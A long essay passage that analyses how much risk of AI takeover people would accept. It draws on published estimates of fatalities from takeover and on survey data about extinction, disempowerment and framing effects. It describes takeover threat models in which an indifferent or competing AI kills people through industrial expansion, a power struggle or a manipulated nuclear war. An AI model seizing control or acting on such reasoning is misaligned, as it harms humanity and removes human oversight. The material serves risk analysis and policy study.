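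Almost nobody signs up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yet one commenter on Bostrom's paper noted that the same arithmetic favors it. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 42 years on average, and a person who is already dead has no life left to lose. Bostrom thinks one reason people don't sign up is that they don't want to wake up cut off from everyone they know. Others may think it will never work, or dislike the cost. But if many people valued extra centuries as the simple model assumes, cryonics should be far more popular.

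Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may differ from what his models recommend, because people hold different beliefs about AI, care about others, or misunderstand their own interests. Someone might accept only a low risk for any of these reasons, or because they don't want to live past 90. The calculations are most useful for finding out which reason applies. If someone wants to live for 1,400 years, says they care only about people alive today, and still refuses a 1% risk when the alternative is never building the AI, an interviewer can ask which part of the calculation they reject.

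## How likely is death if an AI takes over?

Nobody knows how many people would die in an AI takeover. One researcher guesses that about half of all people would die, with a 1 in 4 chance of extinction, while others expect nearly everyone to die. A pollster who describes takeover as either certain death or something people will survive is therefore taking a side.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

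Both sides mostly agree that people would die if AI systems in full control didn't care about them at all. Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, explains why in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials. An AI could surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth, and it could burn the planet's plants and animals as fuel. Even an AI with no use for those resources might kill people because they could build another superintelligence to compete with it.

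People disagree about whether an AI would care slightly about humans, and whether that would be enough to save them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discusses both questions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so his probabilities are educated guesses.

Greenblatt counts some fates as death even if a body or mind carries on. An AI would kill someone in this sense if it rewired their brain against their will and so turned them into a very different person. It would also do so if it uploaded them (scanned their brain and ran it as software), unless they would be fine with this after thinking it over. He uses "extinction" to mean that everyone has died in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

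### How people could die

People could die in the struggle for control. Killing many people might help an AI win or stay in power, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many more. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is fairly weak, since people would still have some chance of stopping it. He guesses that the struggle would kill about 25% of people on average.

Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, which is one reason the estimated risk of death isn't higher. Commenters object that people who seize power want a population to rule and foreign customers to trade with, whereas an AI needs neither. Greenblatt answers that rulers of mineral-rich countries need few citizens too, and that an AI could do better by gaining control slowly than by provoking a war. Another commenter suggests that an AI could trick governments into a nuclear war,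 but Greenblatt thinks even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

People could also die as a side effect of industrial expansion. AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might heat the planet until the oceans boiled, or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt considers this the most likely cause of extinction. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that conflict between AI systems makes this outcome more likely. If several are competing, the one that expands a few days faster may gain a much larger share of resources, so each has a strong incentive not to slow down for people.

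Finally, an AI might kill people on purpose. AI training data includes a lot about people, so a system could end up with strong and strange preferences about them. It might also harm people to threaten someone who cares about them. Greenblatt considers both unlikely and gives an 8% chance that such motives lead to many deaths.

### The cost of sparing the Earth

An AI could avoid the deaths from industrial expansion while giving up very little. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that starts to spread later will reach slightly fewer galaxies. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AI could build factories at full speed, pause to move everyone into shelters, and then carry on. It would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Sparing the Earth itself would mean giving up more, but probably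 still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might mean giving up a trillionth.

Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources (about $100 a year) on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods that most of us don't believe in. He therefore thinks the chance that a takeover kills billions is closer to 50% than to 99%.

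However, an AI wouldn't necessarily spare us just because doing so would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, calculates that about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light falls on the Earth. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors for us would be proportionally the same sacrifice for an AI as giving you $77 would be for Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. Arnault won't send you the money just because he can afford it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could buy only about 2.2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible things to spend $77 on.

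People might not be able to pay for the sunlight either, because they would have to use it to produce something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which lost most of their jobs when cars arrived and weren't always worth the cost of their hay.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks we would be safe simply because space is large, and Yudkowsky says that is the only view he is answering. It doesn't refute Greenblatt or Christiano, who rely on the AI caring slightly about us. Such an AI might spare us, just as Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

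A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that even an AI that cares slightly about people might not give up resources to keep them alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI that would rather have people than no people might still prefer four more galaxies to people. In the commenter's example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 eats only peaches, rather than making 1% of their fruit apples.

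Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent will spend a small share of its resources however rich it becomes. He notes that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even if they normally try to do the most good overall. This seems right about people but is weak evidence about AI. The commenter thinks such motives suit humans better than systems trained to maximise a reward, and nobody has been able to test this on a superintelligence.

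### Why an AI might care

An AI might pick up some concern for people from human writing, or from partly successful attempts to give it good values. It might also spare people because it expects others to reward it for doing so, for example aliens it might later meet who want humans to be alive.

Other deals, known as acausal trade, would involve parties who can never communicate. Each keeps its side because it predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano has suggested a version in which civilisations that kept control of their AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, and might spare people in case it was. Soares has called a related argument "mumbojumbo".

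Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness, by about 60% to 40%. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance that an AI would care enough about people to spare them without trade at about 35%. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide a reason, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody outbids those trying to save people. If kindness and trade were independent, and every AI cared about such trade, about 84% of AI systems would have at least one reason to spare people. If only half of them cared about it, about 59% would.

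Another critic in the same discussion doubts that the rescuers would want what we want. Aliens who were only curious about humans might prefer a frozen copy of humanity from the year of the takeover to a living society that had changed over millions of years. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as death.

### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

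Greenblatt guesses that an AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive in 85% of takeovers. He puts the chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough at 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, it might be racing against other AI systems, or it might neglect such a minor task, as large organisations neglect small good deeds they could easily do.

He thinks the motivation would be much stronger in about 30% of takeovers, and that this lowers the chance of failure to 15%. People would then be safe from industrial expansion in about 72% of takeovers (85% × 85%). Some AI systems may not try to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that the expansion kills a large share of people at about 25%, slightly below the remaining 28%.

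| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Struggle for control | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points, bringing the total chance of death to about 50%.

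The result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. A commenter on the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly at only 10–15%. Putting that figure into Greenblatt's calculation implies that the expansion would kill a large share of people in roughly nine out of ten takeovers.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In 2023 he thought an AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, and he later cut this to about 20%. After publishing the notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction to 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

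Another commenter accepts much of Greenblatt's approach but expects 89% of people to die in a takeover, because they doubt that an AI would kill billions and leave billions alive. They argue that if the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or decide to kill the rest. A society can also hold out and then collapse suddenly, once its hospitals, power grids and armies fail. The commenter compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board.

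This matters because, as Jones acknowledged, many people consider a given chance of extinction worse than the certain death of that share of humanity. They should accept less risk of a takeover that has a 50% chance of killing everyone than of one that is certain to kill half of humanity.

### Soares's reply

Soares answered Greenblatt's notes on Twitter. He welcomed Greenblatt's agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave people, at best, in something like the position of zoo animals. But he thinks an AI's weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping existing people alive wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it.

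He and Yudkowsky explain this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the AI to people who love nature but would happily remove the parasites that eat animals alive. With enough power, such people would preserve an altered version of nature. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably change them too, because its other preferences would affect what it thought a good human was.

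Soares also doubts that aliens would save us. He expects that if an AI sold aliens copies of people, it would first do something most people would call death, such as destroying the originals' bodies and storing their brain scans. The buyers might run several copies of the same person, or wait billions of years before running any. In If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* calls this the most plausible story in which people live on after a takeover, but doesn't consider it a happy one.

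Greenblatt answers similar objections from other commenters. On distortion, he argues that an AI might respect what existing people want rather than value humans as objects to be improved. He asks whether humans would kill aliens who simply wanted to keep their planet, or do something equally bad to them. Some commenters aren't sure that humans would behave well. Others think that respect for the wishes of weaker beings is rare, and that developers who could reliably produce it would already have solved most of the problem of making AI safe.

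He says that keeping people physically alive would burden an AI little more than scanning them before they died, because either would cause only a short delay. An AI that cared what people wanted would therefore have little reason to upload them by force. He also says his estimates would hardly change if he counted all uploads without informed consent as death. A critic replies that an AI might offer people a choice between a bare shelter and a far richer life as software, and that it isn't clear whether choosing the software life would be real consent.

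Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument about how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but that matters only if the AI cares in the way he describes. Neither side can show how likely this is. Soares wrote in 2023 that he wasn't highly confident an AI would deny humanity even a small future, and that he hadn't thought much about the details because losing the rest of the universe mattered far more to him. Greenblatt agrees that people who survived would be disempowered, and calls it "totally insane" to rely on an AI's mercy.

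### What survivors' lives might be like

People might live better after an AI takeover than they do now. The pollster who asked effective altruists for the lowest unacceptable p(doom) also listed eleven possible outcomes. In two of them, AI takes control without bloodshed and human welfare rises rapidly. In one of these, a surveillance state stops people from building rival AI or leaving for other planets. In the other, the AI enforces these limits less intrusively.

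*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence would probably leave people alive but permanently without power. It would have no use for human labour, so it would gain nothing by exploiting people the way people exploit factory-farmed animals for profit. It would need only slight goodwill to give people a small share of its resources, and its technology could make life on that share very good. People would still never control more than a tiny part of the universe, and their descendants could never grow as powerful as the AI systems in charge. A commenter objects that this outcome requires the AI's concern for people to fall within a narrow range. People would die out if it valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them more.

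Other outcomes keep humanity going without most of the people alive today. The pollster's list includes a thousand people who live on a space station forever, and a thousand who wait in a bunker while the Earth overheats and whose descendants later repopulate it. An AI might also freeze everyone and thaw them out when the planet has cooled. The essay's writer suggests the version needing the fewest resources, in which the AI would let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

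For some people, surviving an AI takeover might be worse than dying. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI that grants people's wishes with no safeguards, so that all but the most careful ruin their minds or lives. Another AI satisfies people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love. A third uploads everyone into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first people to master it rule as dictators until the stars die out. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as examples of how an AI's care for people could go wrong, and they expect none of them to happen. Greenblatt thinks threats against people could lead to fates worse than death, but he considers this unlikely.

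### Why "not certain to die" is not enough

Greenblatt doubts that people should act very differently if a takeover would kill 25% of people rather than 90%, since he considers takeover terrible either way. But the death rate greatly affects what risk of takeover someone might accept. A person who cared only about dying, and would accept a 1% risk of it, could accept a 2% risk of takeover on Greenblatt's estimate of how deadly takeover would be, but only a 1% risk if takeover meant certain death.

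For someone who also cares how they would live, the chance of survival can push the threshold either way. Take the voter who values utopia at 100, the present at 40 and death at zero, and suppose that a takeover gives them an even chance of survival:

| Life after a takeover, if they survive | Value of that life | Highest acceptable risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of survival | Not needed | 60% |
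| Better than today | 60 | 86% |
| As good as today | 40 | 75% |
| Much worse than today | 10 | 63% |
| Far worse than death | −100 | 40% |

A voter told only that they might survive has to guess which of these lives the pollster means. Voters who imagine rising welfare under AI rule would accept more than twice the takeover risk that voters who imagine endless suffering would, even if both groups agree on the chance of death.

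Survivors might also miss out on the benefits that made the gamble attractive. An AI could let everyone live out a normal lifespan but not cure ageing. Someone who hoped for Bostrom's 1,400 years would then live 40 more, about as long as they could expect if nobody had built superintelligence.

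## Do people accept more risk if they might survive the takeover?

According to the threshold formula, people who would rather live under AI rule than die should accept a higher risk of takeover if they might survive it. No pollster seems to have tested whether they do. The indirect evidence conflicts. When people compare catastrophes, most focus on how many would die, but in a German survey people disliked losing control of AI about as much as they disliked AI destroying humanity.

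### What the formula predicts

Suppose that a share d of takeovers kills everyone, and that everyone survives the rest and lives under AI rule. If a person values extinction at D and life under AI rule at V, the average value of a takeover is

B = d × D + (1 − d) × V

and the highest acceptable risk of takeover becomes

p* = (G − S) / (G − d × D − (1 − d) × V)

The voter who values utopia at 100, the present at 40 and extinction at zero might value life under AI rule at 30, a little worse than today. They would then accept up to a 60% risk of takeover if every takeover were fatal, 71% if half were and 86% if none were. Although 71% is a higher risk of takeover than 60%, it gives them a lower risk of death, about 35% instead of 60%, because only half of those takeovers are fatal.

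The possibility of survival raises the threshold whenever V is higher than D, and lowers it whenever V is lower. The size of the change also depends on why the voter had that threshold to begin with. All the voters in this table value utopia at 100, and they value extinction at zero unless the table gives another figure:

| Voter's values | All takeovers fatal | Half fatal | A quarter fatal | None fatal |
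|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present 40, life under AI 30 | 60% | 71% | 77% | 86% |
| Present 40, life under AI −50 | 60% | 48% | 44% | 40% |
| Present 99, life under AI 30 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Present 40, life under AI 30, extinction −5,900 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 86% |

Two of these voters would accept a takeover risk of at most 1% if every takeover were fatal. One is almost perfectly happy with the present, and the other dreads extinction, perhaps because it would prevent all later generations from existing. If everyone were guaranteed to survive, the voter who dreads extinction would accept a risk of up to 86%. The happy voter's limit would barely change, because that voter would gain little from utopia and lose a lot under AI rule.

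The guarantee would have to be very reliable, though, because if 1 in 100 takeovers killed everyone, the threshold of the voter who dreads extinction would fall from 86% to 46%. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, but we can't tell from their answers which of these two voters they resemble.

A small chance of a terrible fate could also lower the threshold a lot. Suppose nobody dies in a takeover, and 99 takeovers in 100 lead to a life that the voter values at 30. If the other one leads to endless torture, which the voter values at −10,000, their threshold is 35%. It would be 86% if all 100 led to the life valued at 30.

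One online essay favors accepting far less risk. It describes a choice between non-existence and a gamble with a 98% chance of billions of years of joy and a 2% chance of billions of years of suffering. The writer would gamble only if the chance of suffering were extremely close to zero, and compares a 0.5% chance to spending one hour in a torture chamber for every 199 happy hours. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities might find this comparison fair, but many people would feel differently about guaranteed torture and a small chance of it.

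### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

A pollster could test whether survival matters by asking some people if they would accept a 10% risk of an AI takeover that kills everyone, and others if they would accept a 10% risk of one that everyone survives. No published survey seems to do this.

Even surveys about how likely a catastrophe is often don't separate the two outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a survey that asked each AI researcher one of three questions about extinction. One was about future AI advances in general, another was about advances within the next 100 years, and the third was about disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The third question therefore treated loss of control as a cause of the disaster rather than as a disaster in itself.

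All three questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard. A listener who answered 50% might have expected everyone to die, or most people to survive but be disempowered.

The word "similarly" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule might leave this outcome out because it's less severe than extinction, or include it because humanity would lose its power forever. High answers to these questions are therefore weak evidence that people expect to die.

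### What effective altruists call doom

In the informal poll of effective altruists, respondents first chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom from the pollster's list of eleven. The list ranged from a catastrophe of mass suffering to a future in which everyone is much better off but inequality is much greater. Respondents later gave the lowest p(doom) they would find unacceptable, and the median was 1%.

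About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. This is a little surprising, because many effective altruists care deeply about the long-term future, which humans would no longer control. But the sample is so small that, even if it were a random sample of the forum's users, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%.

One respondent disagreed with the majority and counted even the gentlest takeover on the list, in which human welfare rises rapidly, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

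Another commenter argued that the outcomes in the middle of the list wouldn't last, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power "just end up dead". On this view, nearly every takeover is eventually fatal, so it makes little sense to ask about surviving one.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on whether it includes disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of disempowerment without mass deaths at 60% and considered a deadly catastrophe much less likely. If they gave the catastrophe the poll's median probability of 15%, their p(doom) would be 15% excluding disempowerment and 75% including it.

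This also helps explain very high thresholds. The respondent who would accept an 80% risk of doom mostly had mild disempowerment in mind. If only 1 in 5 dooms is fatal, as in the example with 15% and 60%, a person who values utopia at 100, the present at 40, life under AI rule at about 31 and death at zero would have a threshold of 80%. So someone could accept a risk that high even if they thought life under AI rule would be worse than life today.

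People who don't call disempowerment "doom" may still be unwilling to risk it. They may use the word only for the very worst outcomes but be willing to give up a lot to avoid living under AI rule.

### Disagreement among AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

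Several respondents commented on which outcomes they were counting. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third distinguished losing control from deliberately handing power to a successor species that shares many human values.

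One respondent was less relaxed and thought giving up control would probably go badly, which would make extinction quite likely as well. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even now. If we already have little control over our lives, we might have less to lose from a takeover than the word "disempowerment" suggests.

The organisers published only some of the comments, so we don't know how common each view was. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar ideas about AI. But the comments show that two leaders with the same 25% estimate could have very different thresholds if one is thinking mainly of mass death and the other of a future that might turn out well.

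Another result suggests that many of these leaders don't think survival is enough. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Many people would presumably survive under such a regime.

But the question was about where to direct extra resources, so some respondents may have chosen this danger because few people work on it. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by AI itself. They are unlikely to consider such a takeover harmless, so their answers are a poor guide to how bad they think each outcome would be.

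### Do people dislike losing control as much as dying?

Members of the public have rated both outcomes in at least one survey. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or be in ten years. The researchers used a sample that matched the German population on age, gender, education and other characteristics. Each participant judged a random 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100% to +100%. The averages for some of the statements were:

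| Statement about AI in ten years | Overall rating | Perceived risk | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse it | −66% | 68% | 68% |
| It makes political decisions | −50% | 63% | −17% |
| Humans can no longer control it | −46% | 57% | 18% |
| It destroys humanity | −43% | 42% | −20% |
| It administers justice | −43% | 65% | −29% |
| It is more intelligent than humans | −22% | 49% | 18% |
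| It improves our health | 24% | 5% | 20% |

Participants rated losing control of AI as negatively as the destruction of humanity. If the ratings measured how bad people think each outcome would be, life after a takeover would be worth no more to them than death. In the formula, V would equal D, so the chance of survival wouldn't change anyone's threshold.

But the ratings can't support this interpretation. Participants rated misuse by criminals 23 points worse than the destruction of humanity, and few people would choose extinction to prevent crime. The average rating for AI destroying humanity falls between the second and third most negative of the six options, which means many participants must have chosen an option milder than the most negative one.

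Participants may not have taken the statement seriously, since most did not expect AI to destroy humanity within ten years. However, across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no relationship between how likely people thought something was and how they rated it. They describe the ratings as quick judgments rather than careful assessments, so participants may have been expressing a general impression of AI without comparing survival without control to extinction.

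Only about 230 people rated each statement, so differences under about 10 points could easily be due to chance. We therefore can't say that people in Germany dislike AI politicians more than extinction, or losing control more than either.

The same participants also chose the most important focus for AI governance. The most common answer was human control and supervision (45%), compared with 13% for transparency and 5% for robustness and security. People clearly want humans to stay in charge, but they may want this because they think it will keep them safe. In that case, they might care less about control if they knew they would survive without it.

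In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Americans gave "replacement" and "extinction" as their top reasons not to develop advanced AI. "Replacement" could mean that AI takes power from people who are still alive, which would be a reason to refuse even a takeover that kills no one. It could also mean that AI takes people's jobs.

Another American poll asked about loss of control and destruction separately, but only about how likely each is. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% of respondents therefore saw loss of control as likely but not destruction.

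These answers aren't very consistent. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said both that this is likely and that AI is likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Some respondents may have agreed that almost anything could happen.

### Would people want to live under AI rule?

People's dislike of AI rule seems to depend on what AI would decide. In the German survey, AI that carries out medical diagnoses had a rating of +16%, but AI that decides on treatments had −15%. Participants apparently also like AI much better as an assistant than as a boss, since they rated AI that is always subordinate to people at work at +7% and AI in leadership positions at −30%.

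People don't object to every kind of AI control. They rated AI control of city construction and infrastructure slightly positively (+8%) and AI control of food production at about zero. People may be more willing to give up power over practical matters than over politics and justice, where decisions often depend on whose interests count most. A takeover would give AI control over all of these areas.

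None of the statements described AI rulers who make people's lives better, but participants didn't seem very impressed by such benefits on their own. They rated AI that raises our standard of living only +3%, and AI that increases the wealth of many people −10%. They may have suspected a catch, as people seem to with other offers of abundance.

People also tended to see less benefit in things they thought were riskier. If a pollster described a takeover and added that welfare would rise, respondents who found the takeover frightening might therefore doubt the rise in welfare, and value survival much less than the pollster intended.

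AI researchers may be more open than the public to AI making decisions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about the same 71 statements. The experts generally saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups' views differed notably on topics including political decisions and legal cases, but they largely agreed about medical diagnoses and criminal misuse. An academic who would let AI decide some legal cases may still oppose a takeover, after which people couldn't take that power back.

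A few people hope that AI will eventually replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI that would deserve to take our place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

Someone who believes AI could be a worthy successor to humanity might prefer even a fatal takeover to the present. They would then accept any risk of takeover by an AI they approved of, whether or not people survived. An indifferent AI that turned the Earth into factories would probably disappoint them as much as anyone else.

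No survey seems to have measured how many people want such a successor. The nearest figures come from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 6.5% and 9% of people said it would be good if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Some of them may have been thinking of animals or the environment rather than AI, so the share who want an AI successor could be much smaller.

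### Is extinction much worse than losing most people?

People who object to a fatal takeover mainly because of the deaths should accept more risk when fewer people would die. If they object mainly because humanity would have no future, the number of survivors should matter less to them than whether the survivors could rebuild.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) separated these two concerns with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. These participants then judged whether the difference was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying.

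Someone who sees a bigger difference between losing 80% and losing everyone finds extinction uniquely bad. Fewer people die in that step, but it also ends humanity's future. Parfit took this view himself but expected most people to disagree. He was right about the 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans in the two main samples, until Schubert and colleagues changed the description:

| What participants considered | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
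|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Each participant saw only one version. Those who saw the reminder were told that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. In the version with a much better future, there would be no more war, crime or depression, even if a catastrophe killed 80% of people, because humanity would eventually recover. The percentages exclude the 8% to 22% of participants in each version who ranked the three outcomes differently.

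Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to forget the long-term future unless somebody mentions it. The results with zebras and sterility support the claim about victims, since people presumably feel less strongly about the immediate harm in those cases. The American result for sterility is weaker evidence, because the difference from the basic question could be due to chance.

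The pattern was similar among Oxford students. In the basic version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% when they read about the better future. In a separate sample of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even without a description of the future, and 95% did with one.

We can use the basic question to estimate how much a voter's threshold might rise if some people survived. Suppose a voter values utopia at 100, the present at 40 and extinction at zero. Their threshold for a takeover that killed everyone would be 60%. If they don't find extinction uniquely bad, they must value a catastrophe that kills 80% of people at less than 20, halfway between the present and extinction. If a takeover that killed 80% were no better than that catastrophe, their threshold would be below 75%. Someone who finds extinction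 uniquely bad might have a higher threshold.

However, survivors in the experiment can rebuild and remain in charge of their future, while survivors of an AI takeover can't regain control. Someone who cares most about humanity's future might therefore consider a takeover that everyone survives almost as bad as extinction, or far better if they think people could have good lives under AI for millions of years. A reminder of the long-term future could raise or lower people's thresholds.

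Newer surveys suggest that people have several reasons to object to extinction. Coleman and colleagues report that the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, people considered a painless extinction bad and a painful one worse. A takeover without deaths would avoid that pain, but people who feel a duty to leave later generations a world of their own might still object to it.

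Between 21% and 27% of participants called extinction neither good nor bad. If they meant this literally, a chance to survive a takeover should hardly raise their threshold unless they expected a good life under AI rule. But most participants in these surveys imagined a catastrophe with a lot of suffering, which would be an odd thing to feel neutral about. Some may have answered as if extinction were a distant event that wouldn't affect anyone they knew.

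### Do people adjust their answers to the number of deaths?

The formula assumes that people adjust their thresholds in proportion to how bad a takeover would be. Coleman and colleagues found some evidence that they don't. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before governments and society should make preventing it their very highest priority. The median answer was 20%.

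Someone can put healthcare first and still refuse a 1% risk of extinction from a new technology, so this doesn't measure how much risk people would accept. But it shows how they respond to the scale of a disaster. Participants who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million gave a median answer of only 9.5% for extinction. The comparison with a smaller disaster apparently made them take extinction more seriously.

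People asked about only one kind of takeover may therefore pay little attention to how deadly it is. If they were shown both a fatal takeover and one they would survive, they might distinguish more clearly between them.

When dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, education and homelessness, participants who lowered their answers still gave preventing extinction about the same priority as people who hadn't considered the city. In another experiment, some of 568 Americans took a short course in weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The course made no clear difference to their priorities or to how likely they said extinction would have to be.

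A respondent could likewise say they would accept a higher risk of a takeover they would survive without becoming more willing to vote for superintelligence. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but can't rule out that participants were already weighing probabilities before the course.

### Deaths or loss of control?

Many people would probably find a takeover more acceptable if they survived it, although nobody can say how much more. The best evidence is the basic question about the three catastrophes, because participants had to compare outcomes directly and most gave great weight to the immediate deaths. The German ratings are weaker evidence because participants didn't compare outcomes.

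People who strongly dislike the idea of AI rule could still accept a higher risk of takeover if they might survive it. They could prefer living under AI to dying, just as most people would prefer prison to execution.

But the increase could be very small for people who are happy with their lives today. People who refuse on principle may not accept any more risk, since they might object just as strongly to gambling with other people's freedom as with their lives.

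If respondents don't believe they would survive a takeover, a poll could also hide how much survival matters to them. The commenter who expects powerless people to end up dead would probably refuse a takeover that a pollster described as harmless. If many respondents thought the same, they might refuse fatal and non-fatal takeovers equally often because they expected to die either way, and the pollster might wrongly conclude that they care only about control.

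## How much do the wording and the setting of the question change the answer?

In classic experiments, describing the same risk in different words changed the share of people choosing an option by as much as 50 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about a gamble on superintelligence, so although we can often predict whether a wording would raise or lower acceptance, we can't predict by how much. One of the largest gaps in AI polling arose because the pollster changed the choice itself as well as the words.

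### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same choice in different words. Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. Some students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of them chose the first programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although its results were the same.

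Prospect theory attributes the difference to people's reference point. People who see 200 survivors as a gain want to secure it, while people who see 400 deaths as a loss would rather gamble on avoiding it.

The effect is real but probably smaller than these figures. In Many Labs, a 2014 replication project with more than 6,000 participants, it was about half as large. Some of the effect may also come from ambiguous wording. The psychologist David Mandel (2014) argued that people can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200".

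In the online vote, refusing is the safe choice. A pollster could describe refusing as keeping the life people have now or as letting everyone alive today die of old age, and both descriptions are true if nobody can cure ageing without superintelligence. The first description should make people more cautious, while the second should make them more willing to gamble because it presents refusing as a certain loss. But someone who considers extinction far worse than everyone dying of old age has a strong reason to refuse under either description.

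### A 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues used almost the same odds as the online vote. More than 1,000 patients, doctors and business students imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of surviving five years (34% rather than 22%), but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation treatment.

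In one comparison, participants chose radiation 18% of the time if they read how many patients survived each stage, and 44% of the time if they read how many died. The wording affected the doctors about as much as the patients.

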